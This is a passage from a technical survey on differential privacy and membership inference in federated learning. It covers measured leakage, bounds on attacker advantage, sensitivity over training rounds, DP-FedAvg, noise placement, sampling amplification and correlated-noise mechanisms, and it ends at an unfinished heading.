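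A server or client that breaks the protocol can obtain a stronger membership signal than one that only observes. *Active Membership Inference Attack under Local Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Lai and colleagues, 2023) studies a dishonest server that plants malicious parameters in the global model it sends out. In *Find a Scapegoat* (2025), malicious clients craft their updates to expose the membership of other clients' records. Security arguments that assume an honest-but-curious server do not cover either attack.

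### Measured leakage without a defence

Zhu and colleagues tested their attack with 10 clients and 300 rounds of training. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, it found 67.0% of members with the AlexNet network and 68.7% with ResNet18, at a false positive rate of 0.1%. A simple attack that used only the loss found less than 0.4%. Leakage varied with the task. On photographs of skin diseases, Zhu and colleagues' attack found 62.3% of members with AlexNet but 31.8% with ResNet18. On image-generating diffusion models, it found only 3.0% to 4.5%.

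The attack grew stronger with more local passes over the data and with more clients, perhaps because additional clients enlarge the comparison group. Its success rate rose for most of training, then fell by about five percentage points towards the end, so the last rounds gave the attacker little useful information.

Bai and colleagues tested seven attacks on undefended models as baselines for their own defence, which also provides an independent check on those attacks. They trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 with 10 clients that held similar mixtures of images and made one local pass per round for 100 rounds. The attacks found between 2.2% and 12.4% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Their AUC, the probability that a random member scores higher than a random non-member, ranged from 0.65 to 0.89. The attack by Zhu and colleagues found the 12.4%, but their original paper reported 68.7%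 at the same false-positive rate for the same network and images. The original run had three times as many rounds, which probably explains part of the difference. Because results vary this much between attacks and experiments, a single figure for leakage in federated learning would mean little.

Both groups also varied how much the clients' data differed. They assigned image classes to clients at random with a parameter β, where a smaller β gives each client a more lopsided mixture of classes. The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-100 members that Zhu and colleagues' attack found at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

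| Mixture of classes | Zhu and colleagues | Bai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Similar for all clients | 68.7% | 12.6% |
| β = 10 | 70.7% | 26.5% |
| β = 1 | 81.0% | 58.6% |
| β = 0.5 | Not reported | 76.0% |
| β = 0.1 | 98.9% | Not reported |

Some of this increase is not evidence that the model has memorized individual images. Zhu and colleagues point out that if a client holds only one class, an attacker can infer membership well by looking at the label. That attacker has learned what kind of data the client has, and would wrongly identify an image of the same class as the client's even if the client never held it.

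Models trained on very small datasets can leak membership, as a 2025 genomics exercise run by the US standards agency NIST shows. Four clients trained networks to predict the colour of soybean seed coats from 125,767 gene variants, and the attacker was a server colluding with one of the clients. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (De Carvalho Bertoli, 2026) describes the attack that scored highest against the undefended models. The attacker could only submit inputs and read the models' outputs, and had to assign each of 73 records to the client that had trained on it or to none, which combines record membership with source inference. The attack assigned 53.4% of the records correctly, compared with about 26% for random assignment.

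In a separate test on the colluding client's model, the attack identified all 13 members and wrongly flagged at most three of 103 non-members. The sample was tiny, the test took place outside a full federated run, and the models had trained for 100 passes over the data, which encourages memorisation. The result is good evidence that small, high-dimensional datasets can leak badly, but it doesn't show how often deployed systems leak.

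Secure aggregation hides the individual updates that some attacks need, but the combined model still fits the clients' training data and can leak membership. Zhu and colleagues say that secure aggregation blocks their attack. Bai and colleagues tested several attacks on the combined model of a group of undefended clients. Zhu and colleagues' attack found 1.5% of members, down from 12.4%, and its AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.68. But an attack that tracks the loss over the rounds did no worse, finding 13.3% of members, up from 10.5%. *IntraShuffler* (2026) also cites earlier work in which membership inference succeeded despite secure aggregation.

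### What a privacy guarantee allows any attacker

Experiments measure only the attacks that somebody has thought of. A differential privacy guarantee limits all of them at once, including attacks by someone who knows every other record. Let S be the set of outputs for which the attacker says "member". Applying the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy to S gives the inequality that *That which we call private* (2019) uses:

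true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ.

With δ = 0, this implies Yeom and colleagues' upper bound of e^ε − 1 on advantage. Because advantage cannot exceed 1, that bound is uninformative once ε exceeds 0.69. *That which we call private* tightens it to 1 − e^(−ε) + δe^(−ε), which is always at most 1.

Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, obtain a sharper limit by also applying the definition to the outputs for which the attacker says "non-member":

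1 − false positive rate ≤ e^ε × (1 − true positive rate) + δ.

Write A for the advantage. Adding the two inequalities gives 1 + A ≤ e^ε(1 − A) + 2δ, which rearranges to

A ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

The table uses δ close to 0.

| ε | Limit of Yeom and colleagues | Sharper limit on advantage | Highest true positive rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.05 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 1.72 (no restriction) | 0.46 | 2.7% |
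| 2 | 6.39 (no restriction) | 0.76 | 7.4% |
| 10 | 22,025 (no restriction) | 0.9999 | Over 99.99% |

The sharper limit is the tightest one that depends only on ε and holds for every mechanism. *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (2022) notes that some attackers reach it. For example, suppose someone reports a private bit truthfully with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and otherwise reports the opposite. For ε = 1, these probabilities are 73% and 27%. An attacker who always believes the report has an advantage of 0.46, which matches the value in the table.

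Training with Gaussian noise usually protects better than its ε suggests. Under μ-GDP, an attacker's advantage is at most 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, which is also the limit on the change in any event's probability. An attacker distinguishing N(0,1) from N(μ,1) reaches this limit with a cut-off halfway between the means. The limit is 0.20 for μ = 0.5, 0.38 for μ = 1 and 0.68 for μ = 2. For DP-SGD in a setting with ε = 4, *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) limits the advantage to about 0.36 by analysing the noise, whereas converting ε alone gives a limit of about 0.97.

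Advantage overstates how well Gaussian noise protects against an attacker who wants to be certain about a few people. Pure ε-differential privacy limits the true positive rate to e^ε times the false positive rate, but under μ-GDP the ratio between them has no fixed limit. *On Choosing the μ Parameter in Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Kulynych and Honkela, 2026) reports that for μ = 1 the ratio can reach 9 at a false positive rate of 1%, 18 at 0.1% and 55 at 0.001%. Kulynych and Honkela recommend treating μ = ε/5 as a cautious equivalent of a pure guarantee, which pairs ε = 1 with μ = 0.2. Choosing μ so that both guarantees have the same limit on advantage would instead pair ε = 1 with μ = 1.23, about six times as high.

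If everything the server saw satisfied example-level μ = 1, no attack could find more than 1.8% of members at 0.1% false positives when the non-members came from outside the system. If the non-members belonged to other clients, the relevant value would be μ = 2 and the limit would be 13.8%. Zhu and colleagues found 68.7% of members when no defence was used. A later section covers attacks on models with a privacy guarantee.

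Humphries and colleagues warn that differential privacy's limits on membership inference can fail when the members of a training set resemble one another and differ from non-members. When they used a clustering algorithm to split datasets into members and non-members, off-the-shelf attacks sometimes achieved perfect membership inference even on models trained with differential privacy. The guarantee still held, but it limits only the influence of a single record, and the model can still learn what members look like from many related records. Records in one client's dataset are often related in this way, because a hospital's patients come from one region and a phone's messages from one person. A client-level guarantee does limit such inferences, as long as different clients' data are independent, because it covers the replacement of everything the client holds.

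## How a change in one client's data spreads through training

Comparing two runs of federated averaging round by round bounds how far the model can move when one client's data changes. The bound is small for some convex models, but for deep networks it soon exceeds any distance the models could move.

### Comparing two runs

Suppose two runs of FedAvg start from the same initial model but train on datasets D and D′, which differ only in one client's data. Both runs use the same random choices, including the batches and any noise added during training. Any distance between the two models then comes from the changed data. After t rounds, this distance is sₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖, so s₀ = 0.

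Let φ be the map that one round applies to the global model when the clients hold D, and let φ′ be the map when they hold D′, both without the shared noise. Sun and colleagues introduce an intermediate result, φ′(wₜ), which starts from the first run's model but trains on the second run's data. By the triangle inequality,

‖φ(wₜ) − φ′(w′ₜ)‖ ≤ ‖φ(wₜ) − φ′(wₜ)‖ + ‖φ′(wₜ) − φ′(w′ₜ)‖.

Let γ be the largest distance that a round can create between runs that start from the same model but use different data. Let ρ be the largest factor by which a round can stretch the distance between runs that use the same data but start from different models. Then

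sₜ₊₁ ≤ ρsₜ + γ,

and after T rounds

s_T ≤ γ(1 + ρ + … + ρ^(T−1)).

If ρ is below 1, old differences fade and the bound levels off at γ/(1 − ρ). If ρ = 1, the bound grows in proportion to T, and if ρ is above 1, it grows exponentially.

To find γ, suppose that every client clips its gradient to length C in each local step. Its model then moves by at most ηC per step and ηCK per round, so the changed client's two possible updates are at most 2ηCK apart. The other clients send identical updates, because they have the same data and the same starting model. Averaging over m clients gives

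γ = 2ηCK/m.

This value holds whether one record or all of the client's data changes. If the server selects only q clients per round, γ is 2ηCK/q in the rounds the changed client joins and zero in the others.

### How a round stretches or shrinks a distance

Take two models w and w′, and let each make one local step on the same batch. If their gradients are g and g′, the step changes the difference between the models from w − w′ to (w − w′) − η(g − g′). A loss is L-smooth if its gradient changes by at most L times the distance the parameters move. The step therefore stretches the distance by a factor of at most 1 + ηL. Averaging over clients cannot stretch it further, so K steps give

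ρ = (1 + ηL)^K.

The worst case occurs on a ridge, where gradient descent pushes the two models down opposite sides.

A convex loss has no ridges. Its gradients satisfy (g − g′) · (w − w′) ≥ ‖g − g′‖²/L, so expanding the squared distance after the step gives

‖(w − w′) − η(g − g′)‖² ≤ ‖w − w′‖² − η(2/L − η)‖g − g′‖².

For η ≤ 2/L the distance cannot grow, and ρ is at most 1.

If the loss is β-strongly convex, each step brings the models closer together. Such a loss is (β/2)‖w‖² plus a convex remainder. The quadratic part shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − ηβ, and for η ≤ 2/(L + β) the remainder does not undo this. K steps give

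ρ = (1 − ηβ)^K.

*Privacy Amplification by Mixing and Diffusion Mechanisms* (2019) uses such factors to analyse the privacy of noisy gradient descent, and *Privacy Amplification by Iteration for ADMM with (Strongly) Convex Objective Functions* (2023) does the same.

When no step can increase the distance between two models, changing a single example has much less effect than changing a whole client. The phone in the earlier example has 500 messages and makes five passes in batches of 50, so K = 50 and each message appears in five batches. If every example's gradient has length at most C, replacing one message changes the average gradient of each of those batches by at most 2C/50. The example-level γ is therefore 5 × η × 2C/50 divided by m, or 0.2ηC/m. The client-level value is 100ηC/m, which is 500 times as large.

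### Where clipping preserves these factors

Clipping replaces a gradient longer than C with the nearest vector of length C. This is projection onto a ball, as *Evading Curse of Dimensionality in Unconstrained Private GLMs via Private Gradient Descent* (2020) describes it, and it never increases the distance between two vectors. Clipped gradients therefore still differ by at most L times the distance between the models. Sun and colleagues prove the non-convex factor (1 + ηL)^K for unclipped gradients, and this bound extends their proof to clipped ones.

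The factors for convex losses do not hold in general once gradients are clipped. *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without Convexity and Smoothness* (2024) raises the question of whether one can prove that a clipped step on a convex, smooth loss never increases the distance between two points. The loss 5x² + ½y², which is 10-smooth and 1-strongly convex, shows that the distance can increase. Its gradient is (10, 10) at (1, 10) and (20, 15) at (2, 15).

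With η = 0.01, an ordinary step reduces the distance between these points from 5.099 to 5.031. Clipping to length 1 turns the gradients into (0.707, 0.707) and (0.8, 0.6), and the step then increases the distance to 5.100. Without clipping, the point with the larger y has the larger gradient in the y direction, so the step moves it further towards zero. Clipping shortens that point's gradient more, which leaves it with the smaller y component, 0.6 compared with 0.707. For this loss, the distance can grow by almost 1% per step where gradients are only slightly longer than the clipping length.

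*Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) therefore applies its convex results to clipped gradients only for generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression. In these models, the loss on an example x depends on the parameters w only through the weighted sum x · w. Every gradient from that example is a multiple of x, so clipping changes only the multiplier, which remains non-decreasing in x · w. The clipped gradient is then the gradient of another convex loss. For these models, the bound ρ ≤ 1 holds if clients clip each example's gradient before averaging the batch.

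Clipping can also remove the contraction that strong convexity provides. For the loss (β/2)w², two models far from zero on the same side both have gradients of length C after clipping, so they take equal steps and stay the same distance apart. *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) avoids this in regularised logistic regression by clipping only the part of the gradient that comes from the data. The penalty on large parameters does not depend on anyone's data, so its gradient needs no clipping, and this gradient supplies the factor 1 − ηβ. *Convex Approximation of Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Hidden State Differential Privacy* (2024) applies the same idea to a convex substitute for a small neural network.

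### An example with 100 clients

Let η = 0.01, L = 10, C = 1, K = 5 and m = 100. Then γ = 2 × 0.01 × 1 × 5/100 = 0.001. The table shows how far apart the two models can be if clipping preserves the convex factors.

| Assumption about the loss | ρ | Bound after 10 rounds | Bound after 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, β = 1 | 0.951 | 0.008 | 0.019 |
| Convex | 1 | 0.010 | 0.050 |
| Non-convex | 1.61 | 0.19 | 3.7 × 10⁷ |
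| None, clipping alone | – | 1 | 5 |

In the strongly convex case, the bound levels off at 0.001/(1 − 0.951), or about 0.02. The exact minimiser of the same objective has a client-level sensitivity of 2C/(βm) = 0.02, by the earlier argument for output perturbation. A designer who releases only the final model can therefore run as many rounds as needed and add about the same noise as for exact minimisation.

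The last row of the table follows from the maximum step length. Each run moves its global model by at most ηCK = 0.05 per round, so two runs separate by at most 0.1 per round and are at most 5 apart after 50 rounds. The non-convex recursion allows a distance of over 10⁷ from round 48 onwards. It is this loose because the factor 1 + ηL allows gradients to differ by L times the distance, however large the distance becomes. Clipped gradients differ by at most 2C, so exponential growth must stop at a distance of around 2C/L = 0.2. Applying the smaller of the two limits in every round gives a bound of 4.2 after 50 rounds.

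The early exponential growth can occur with the double-well loss from the earlier section on stability. Two models on either side of the ridge at w = 0 separate exponentially at first, then settle in different minima about 2 apart. But a worst-case bound assumes such a ridge for every client at every step, so a huge bound is not evidence that a particular network is unstable. Even the corrected bound is too large to be useful for output perturbation. For μ = 1, it would require noise with a standard deviation of 4.2 in every coordinate, although the whole model has moved by at most 2.5.

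### Local steps and learning rates

With a fixed number of rounds, γ grows in proportion to the number of local steps, K, and ρ grows exponentially with K if the loss is non-convex. With a fixed total number of steps, K matters much less. In the example, the non-convex bound is 3.7 × 10⁷ for 50 rounds of five steps and 4.5 × 10⁷ for 250 rounds of one step. The convex bound is 0.05 in both cases. In experiments, Sun and colleagues found that a larger K increased the distance during training but not the level at which it settled.

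Reducing the learning rate over time greatly lowers the non-convex bound. If the rate in round t of the example is 0.01/t, the bound after 50 rounds falls from 3.7 × 10⁷ to less than 0.015, because the product of the stretching factors then grows only as a power of the number of rounds. But training is slower, since the model can move at most 0.22 in those 50 rounds instead of 2.5.

The measured effect is more modest. Sun and colleagues trained LeNet, a small image network, for 600 rounds with different learning-rate schedules. They measured a sensitivity of 37.98 with a constant rate, 29.03 when the rate fell from round to round, and 24.68 when it fell at every step. Lowering the rate within each round but resetting it for the next gave 38.15, no improvement on the constant rate.

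With the constant rate, the measured sensitivity rose from 19.77 after 100 rounds to 36.37 after 400, then rose by less than 2 over the next 200. The non-convex recursion does not predict this plateau. Sensitivity also depended on the network. After 1,000 rounds, it was 24.17 for ResNet-18 and 36.58 for ViT-Small, although Sun and colleagues write that ViT-Small's sensitivity does not exceed ResNet-18's.

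The number of clients had a smaller effect than expected from the formula for γ. Increasing it from 20 to 80 reduces γ by 75%, but on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, it reduced the sensitivity after 500 rounds by 43%, from about 30 to about 17. Giving each client 500 examples instead of 100 made almost no difference, although for a convex loss, with K and the batch size fixed, it would reduce the effect of one changed example by 80%. One possible explanation is that the two runs of a deep network drift towards different solutions, after which the size of the original change hardly matters.

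### Differences between clients' data

With clipping, the bound 2ηCK/m is the same however much the clients' data differ, but the actual effect of changing one client's data can still depend on the mix of data across clients. *A Consistency Principle for Federated Learning* (Sun and Tao, 2026) gives an example in which half the clients have the loss ½(w − 1)² and the other half have ½(w + 1)². At the global optimum, w = 0, the average gradient is zero, but each client's gradient has length 1.

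Replacing a client of one kind with one of the other kind changes its gradient by 2 in every round, even after training has converged. If all clients had the same loss, their gradients would vanish at the optimum and swapping two of them would change nothing. Every client's loss has the same curvature, so the differences between clients affect only γ here, not ρ.

Sun, Niu and Wei (2023), in *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning via Stability*, prove a version of this for convex losses without clipping. They replace one example with a fresh draw from the same client's distribution and bound the expected distance between the two models. Each round adds an amount that grows with the client's step sizes and is proportional to

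(2GDᵢ + average length of the global gradient + σ_g)/(mn).

Here G is the largest possible gradient length, and σ_g measures how much gradients vary between a client's examples. Dᵢ is the total variation distance between client i's distribution and the pooled one. This distance is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap. The global gradient can shrink towards zero as training converges, but the term 2GDᵢ does not.

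This bound averages over datasets because uniform stability, which considers only the worst case, describes the effect of differences between clients poorly. *Generalization Error Analysis for Attack-Free and Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Learning with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses averages for the same reason. For privacy, however, a designer cannot add less noise just because the current clients have similar data.

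### Holding clients near the global model

FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that adds a proximal term, (α/2)‖w − wₜ‖², to each client's loss. The term pulls the local model back towards the global model wₜ from which the round started. In each step it multiplies the local model's displacement from wₜ by 1 − ηα, so the effects of early steps fade. Sun and colleagues show that

γ ≤ (2C/m) × (1 − (1 − ηα)^K)/α < 2C/(mα),

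however many local steps the clients take. If α is larger than L, then ρ is also below α/(α − L) for any K. This limit is still above 1 because each run pulls its clients towards its own global model, and the two global models differ.

The proximal term helps most when clients take many steps. With K = 50 in the example above, plain FedAvg has ρ = 117 and γ = 0.01. A proximal weight of α = 20 brings ρ below 2 and γ below 0.001. For a strongly convex loss, the term may have no lasting benefit. If every client solves its local problem exactly, γ is 2C/(m(α + β)) and ρ is α/(α + β), so the bound levels off at 2C/(mβ) for every α, and a larger α only slows the approach to that level.

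Sun and colleagues also measured the effect on an image classifier after 600 rounds, with clients adding Gaussian noise to their uploads.

| Proximal weight α in Noisy-FedProx | Measured sensitivity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same as Noisy-FedAvg) | 31.33 | 60.67% |
| 0.01 | 30.97 | 60.69% |
| 0.1 | 18.52 | 60.94% |
| 1 | 6.34 | 56.33% |

A weight of 0.1 reduced the sensitivity by 41% without loss of accuracy. A weight of 1 reduced it by 80% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points.

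The formulas above probably do not explain these reductions. The bound on ρ requires α > L, and L is usually far above 1 for deep networks. The change in γ is also too small to explain them. With five local steps and a learning rate of 0.1, setting α to 0.1 lowers the bound on γ by only 2%, and setting it to 1 lowers the bound by 18%. The proximal term may instead change how training proceeds over hundreds of rounds. Sun and colleagues note that a large α makes each step less efficient, and models that learn more slowly have less opportunity to separate.

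Sun and colleagues conclude from these measurements that Noisy-FedProx has far better privacy than Noisy-FedAvg. The figures are encouraging, but they come from particular datasets, so noise calibrated to 18.52 would not guarantee privacy. Their separate theorems on privacy after many rounds, examined in a later section, do not rely on measured distances.

### Stability bounds for generalisation

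Most researchers who derive stability bounds for federated learning want to predict how well a model will perform on new data. They compare two training runs in the same way, but usually bound the expected change in loss, or an average distance between models, when one example is replaced. The bounds below therefore concern generalisation, not privacy.

Shen, Sun and Tao (2026), in *Rethinking the Personalized Relaxed Initialization in the Federated Learning*, study non-convex losses with a learning rate of c/t in round t. If q clients take part in each round, their bound on the generalisation gap is proportional to

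(qKT)^p/(mn), where p = cKL/(1 + cKL),

apart from a factor that depends on the loss and the gradient noise. With cL = 0.1, the exponent p is 0.09 for one local step, 0.5 for ten and 0.91 for a hundred. The gap could thus grow almost in proportion to the total number of steps when K is large. Shen and colleagues conclude that federated learning always needs more data than centralised training to be equally stable. Their evidence is a comparison of two upper bounds, which cannot establish that.

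They also propose starting each client's local training from a point shifted away from its previous local model. With a shift coefficient r, this multiplies their bound by (1 + 2r)^(−1/(1 + cKL)), which reduces it by about 9% for r = 0.1 and cKL = 1. Sun and Tao add that this comparison depends on a condition on the learning-rate schedule, and that the condition can fail late in training if r stays fixed.

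More local steps can worsen stability and still improve the final model. *Understanding Generalization of Federated Learning* (Zeng, Wu and colleagues, 2024) bounds the expected squared distance between two runs. This bound grows in proportion to the number of local steps, K, even though the local learning rate shrinks as K rises. It also grows with the differences between clients. However, more local steps lower the paper's bound on excess risk (the test loss minus the lowest achievable training loss), because faster optimisation outweighs the loss of stability. A privacy bound has no optimisation term to offset a larger distance, although training that needs fewer rounds also releases fewer models.

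*Improving Generalization in Federated Learning with Highly Heterogeneous Data* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that reduces the learning rate within each round and averages the global model over successive rounds. On CIFAR-100, with data that differed greatly between clients, the method reached 50.3% accuracy, compared with 45.8% for FedAvg. Its generalisation bound contains the factor 1 + (2 + 1/(KT))^(K−1)/T, where K is the number of local steps per round and T is the number of rounds. For 1,000 rounds, this factor is 1.016 with five local steps but about 6 × 10¹¹ with fifty, so the bound is informative only when K is small.

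Similar bounds exist for decentralised training, in which clients average their models with their neighbours' instead of through a server. *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD* (2026) bounds the stability of each client's model by a weighted sum of the learning rates, so smaller learning rates give a smaller bound. The weights reflect how much of the client's earlier models remains after repeated averaging.

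## How clipping and noise produce a privacy guarantee

When the training code limits each client's contribution in every round, the designer can choose the noise without knowing how stable the network is.

### One round of DP-FedAvg

McMahan and colleagues introduced DP-FedAvg, the standard client-level method, in their work on keyboard prediction. *DP-LAC* (2026) still describes it as the de facto algorithm. With clipping norm C and noise multiplier z, one round runs as follows.

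1. The server selects clients, either all m of them or each one independently with probability q, and sends them the model wₜ.
2. Each selected client trains on its own data and computes its update uᵢ, as in ordinary FedAvg.
3. The client clips the whole update: uᵢ ← uᵢ · min(1, C/‖uᵢ‖).
4. The server adds up the clipped updates and adds independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation zC to each coordinate of the sum.
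5. The server divides the result by the expected number of selected clients, m or qm, and adds it to wₜ.

In the previous section, C limited each gradient during local training. Here it limits the client's whole update after K local steps.

If the server replaces one client's update with zero, the sum changes by at most C. This holds for any model, data and local training procedure, even one that diverges, because step 3 clips every update to norm at most C. Each round is therefore a Gaussian mechanism with sensitivity C and noise standard deviation zC, so it satisfies μ-GDP with μ = 1/z.

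Replacing the client's data, rather than zeroing its update, can change the sum by up to 2C, which doubles μ. Published guarantees for federated systems are often based on zeroing, and so are the values of μ below unless marked as replacement.

A changed client also alters the next global model and, through it, every other client's later updates. That feedback made the bounds in the previous section grow exponentially, but here it adds no further privacy loss. Given wₜ₊₁, the other clients' updates in the next round have the same distribution under both datasets, and only the changed client's clipped update can differ. The observer learned about the client's earlier influence from wₜ₊₁, and the total already includes the privacy loss of releasing that model.

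This argument applies to an observer who sees every intermediate model, and its bound on the total privacy loss grows with every round. A later section examines whether the actual loss also grows with every round when the observer sees only the final model.

### An example with 1,000 clients

Suppose 1,000 clients all take part in each of 100 rounds, with C = 1 and z = 10. Each round has μ = 1/10, and by the composition rule the whole run has

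μ = √100/10 = 1,

which corresponds to ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If neighbouring datasets replace a client's data, μ is 2 and ε is about 10.

The noise in the average has a standard deviation of 10/1,000 = 0.01 per coordinate. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise vector typically has a length of 1, the maximum possible length of the average update.

The amount of noise that reaches the model depends on the number of clients, although that number does not appear in the formula for μ. With ten times as many clients and ten times the noise multiplier, the noise in the average stays at 0.01 while μ falls to 0.1. Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this scaling on Google's phone keyboard in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (2023). Training with 500 phones per round and z = 0.54 gave about the same final accuracy as training with 6,500 phones per round and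 z = 7.

### Clipping each example instead

DP-SGD can run inside each client's local training. In each step, the client computes a separate gradient for each example in the batch, clips each gradient to length at most C and sums the clipped gradients. It then adds noise of standard deviation zC to the sum, divides by the batch size and takes the step. Zeroing one example's gradient changes the sum by at most C, so this method protects single examples.

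The phone with 500 messages makes five passes per round in batches of 50, so each message enters five steps per round, or 500 steps in 100 rounds. Example-level μ is then √500/z, so μ = 1 requires z of about 22.4.

The same noise barely protects the phone's owner as a client. Zeroing the gradients of all 500 messages can move the sum by 50C in each of 5,000 steps, so the client-level μ is √5,000 × 50/22.4, or about 158. But client-level clipping protects single messages too, because changing one message is a special case of replacing the client's data. In the example with 1,000 clients, the replacement value of μ = 2 therefore covers any change to one message.

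### Who adds the noise

Noise that the server adds does not protect clients from the server. Clients can instead add noise before uploading. Each client can add enough to protect its own upload, or a small share that adds up to enough only when the uploads are summed. The table compares these options for the example with 1,000 clients, where each option gives μ = 1 after 100 rounds against the strongest observer it protects against.

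| Who adds the noise | Noise in each upload | Noise in the average | Guarantee covers the server? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted server | None | 0.01 | No |
| Each client, enough for its own upload | 10 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Clients in shares, with secure aggregation | 0.32 | 0.01 | Yes, if enough clients add their shares |

When each of 1,000 clients protects its own upload, the noise in the average is √1,000, or about 32, times as large as with a trusted server. The squared error is larger by a factor equal to the number of clients, as *Dropout-Robust Mechanisms for Differentially Private and Fully Decentralized Mean Estimation* (Sabater, Ben Mokhtar and Ramon, 2025) also reports.

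Example-level protection against the server needs much less noise, because one message has little influence on a phone's average gradient. Auddy and colleagues consider clients that each send one noisy gradient per round, computed on all n of their examples. Each client adds noise of standard deviation 2C√T/(μn), which is enough for the guarantee to hold when one example is replaced. With n = 500 messages, T = 100 rounds and C = μ = 1, the standard deviation is 0.04 per phone, or about 0.0013 in the average over 1,000 phones.

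When m clients share the noise, each adds noise of standard deviation zC/√m, so the noise in the sum has standard deviation zC. *DP-FedPGN* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses shares of this size. Individual uploads then have only a weak guarantee, μ = 32 over 100 rounds, so protection against the server again depends on secure aggregation.

The guarantee also depends on the other clients. If 300 of the 1,000 clients drop out after training, their noise is missing from the sum. The standard deviation of the total noise falls from 10 to 8.4, and μ for the run rises to 1.2 if this happens in every round. Clients that reveal their noise to the server have the same effect, because the server can subtract it. A designer can allow for both by having every client add more noise.

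Secure aggregation also requires integers, so clients must scale and round their updates. Rounding can make a clipped vector longer than C. Xu and colleagues limit the extra length and use the resulting larger bound in their privacy calculation. In their system, however, the server adds noise after secure aggregation, so the differential privacy guarantee protects users only from those who receive the noisy models.

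### Random sampling

If a client takes part in a round only with probability q, and the observer does not learn whether it did, the round reveals less about that client. Suppose the round would satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the client always took part. For any set of outputs, let p₀ be its probability without the client and p₁ its probability with the client. With sampling, the probability is

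(1 − q)p₀ + qp₁ ≤ (1 − q)p₀ + q(e^ε p₀ + δ) = (1 + q(e^ε − 1))p₀ + qδ.

A similar calculation covers the opposite direction. Sampling thus lowers ε to ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) and δ to qδ, an effect called privacy amplification by sampling. For ε = 1 and q = 0.001, the new ε is about 0.0017.

The simple rule for μ doesn't hold for a sampled Gaussian release, so software usually computes the total privacy loss over many rounds numerically. McMahan and colleagues give an example with a million users, an average of 1,000 per round and z = 1. After 1,000 rounds, each user has taken part once on average, and ε is 1.28 at δ ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. If an observer knew that a user took part in exactly one round, and which round it was, the guarantee would be μ = 1, or ε of about 5.2 at the same δ. Most of the protection in this example therefore comes from uncertainty about who took part and when.

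The calculation requires the server to select each client independently with the stated probability. A different analysis is needed if the server chooses a fixed number of clients or works through a shuffled list. The selection must also stay secret from the observer. If the server contacts the clients itself, its operator can see which ones were selected, so amplification does not strengthen the guarantee against the operator.

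Uniform sampling is difficult with phones because they usually train only while charging, idle and on an unmetered network. Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe a Japanese keyboard model trained over 38 days. Of the 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 20.5 million never received a training task. Phones that were available often, or when few others were, had a better chance of selection. An analysis that assumed uniform sampling would have overstated the privacy of those phones' owners.

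### Noise that cancels across rounds

With plain averaging, the current model is the initial model plus all the noisy updates so far. If the noise is independent between rounds, it accumulates, and after 100 rounds its standard deviation is ten times that of one round. DP-FTRL (differentially private follow-the-regularised-leader) reduces this accumulation by making each round's noise cancel part of the earlier noise.

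In a simple version, the server draws fresh noise Zₜ of standard deviation σ each round and adds Zₜ − ½Zₜ₋₁ to the sum of updates. After 100 rounds, the accumulated noise is Z₁₀₀ + ½(Z₁ + … + Z₉₉), which has a standard deviation of 5.1σ, compared with 10σ if the server had added Zₜ alone.

The noise has to be larger, which offsets part of this gain, because an observer who knows how the noise is generated can undo the cancellation. Adding half of the previous reconstructed value to each release leaves independent noise Zₜ, but each update then also affects later reconstructed values. A client that took part once moves these values by up to C, C/2, C/4 and so on, a total distance of up to C√(4/3), or 1.15C. For μ = 1, σ must therefore be 1.15C, and the accumulated noise after 100 rounds is 5.9C, compared with 10C for independent noise with the same guarantee.

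Because of the echoes, the timing of a client's contributions also matters. Two contributions can move the reconstructed values by 2C in total if they are in consecutive rounds, but by only about 1.63C if they are far apart. With independent noise, the distance is 1.41C in both cases.

Matrix mechanisms generalise this recipe. Let X be a matrix with one row for each round's sum of clipped updates, and let Z contain independent noise. The server releases X + H⁻¹Z, where H is a lower-triangular matrix. Multiplying by H gives HX + Z, so the privacy guarantee depends on the sensitivity of HX. The designer chooses H to minimise the noise in the running sums for a given guarantee. In the simple version, H has 1 on its main diagonal, ½ on the diagonal below, ¼ on the next, and so on.

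*A Hassle-free Algorithm for Private Learning in Practice* (McMahan, Xu and Zhang, 2024) compares several choices for 2,052 rounds in which each client takes part up to six times, at least 342 rounds apart. The table gives the root-mean-square noise in the running sums for C = 1 and μ = 1. The value for independent noise follows from the same formula.

| Mechanism | Noise in the running sums |
|---|---|
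| Independent noise | 78.5 |
| Tree aggregation | 15.0 |
| Buffered linear Toeplitz (BLT) | 10.8 |
| Banded matrix factorisation | 10.2 |

Tree aggregation, the oldest of the correlated methods, adds noise to partial sums arranged in a binary tree. Banded matrix factorisation adds the least noise here, but the server has to store hundreds of noise vectors, each as large as the model. BLT needs about four such vectors, and it works better than the banded method when the designer misjudges the number of rounds or the gap between a client's contributions.

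Correlated noise suits phones because its guarantee requires only a limit on how often each phone takes part and a minimum number of rounds between its contributions, not random selection. Xu and colleagues put a timer on each phone that blocks it from training for a set period, such as 48 or 144 hours, after it takes part. Once training ends, they work out the actual number of rounds between contributions and use it in the privacy calculation.

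### Google's keyboard models

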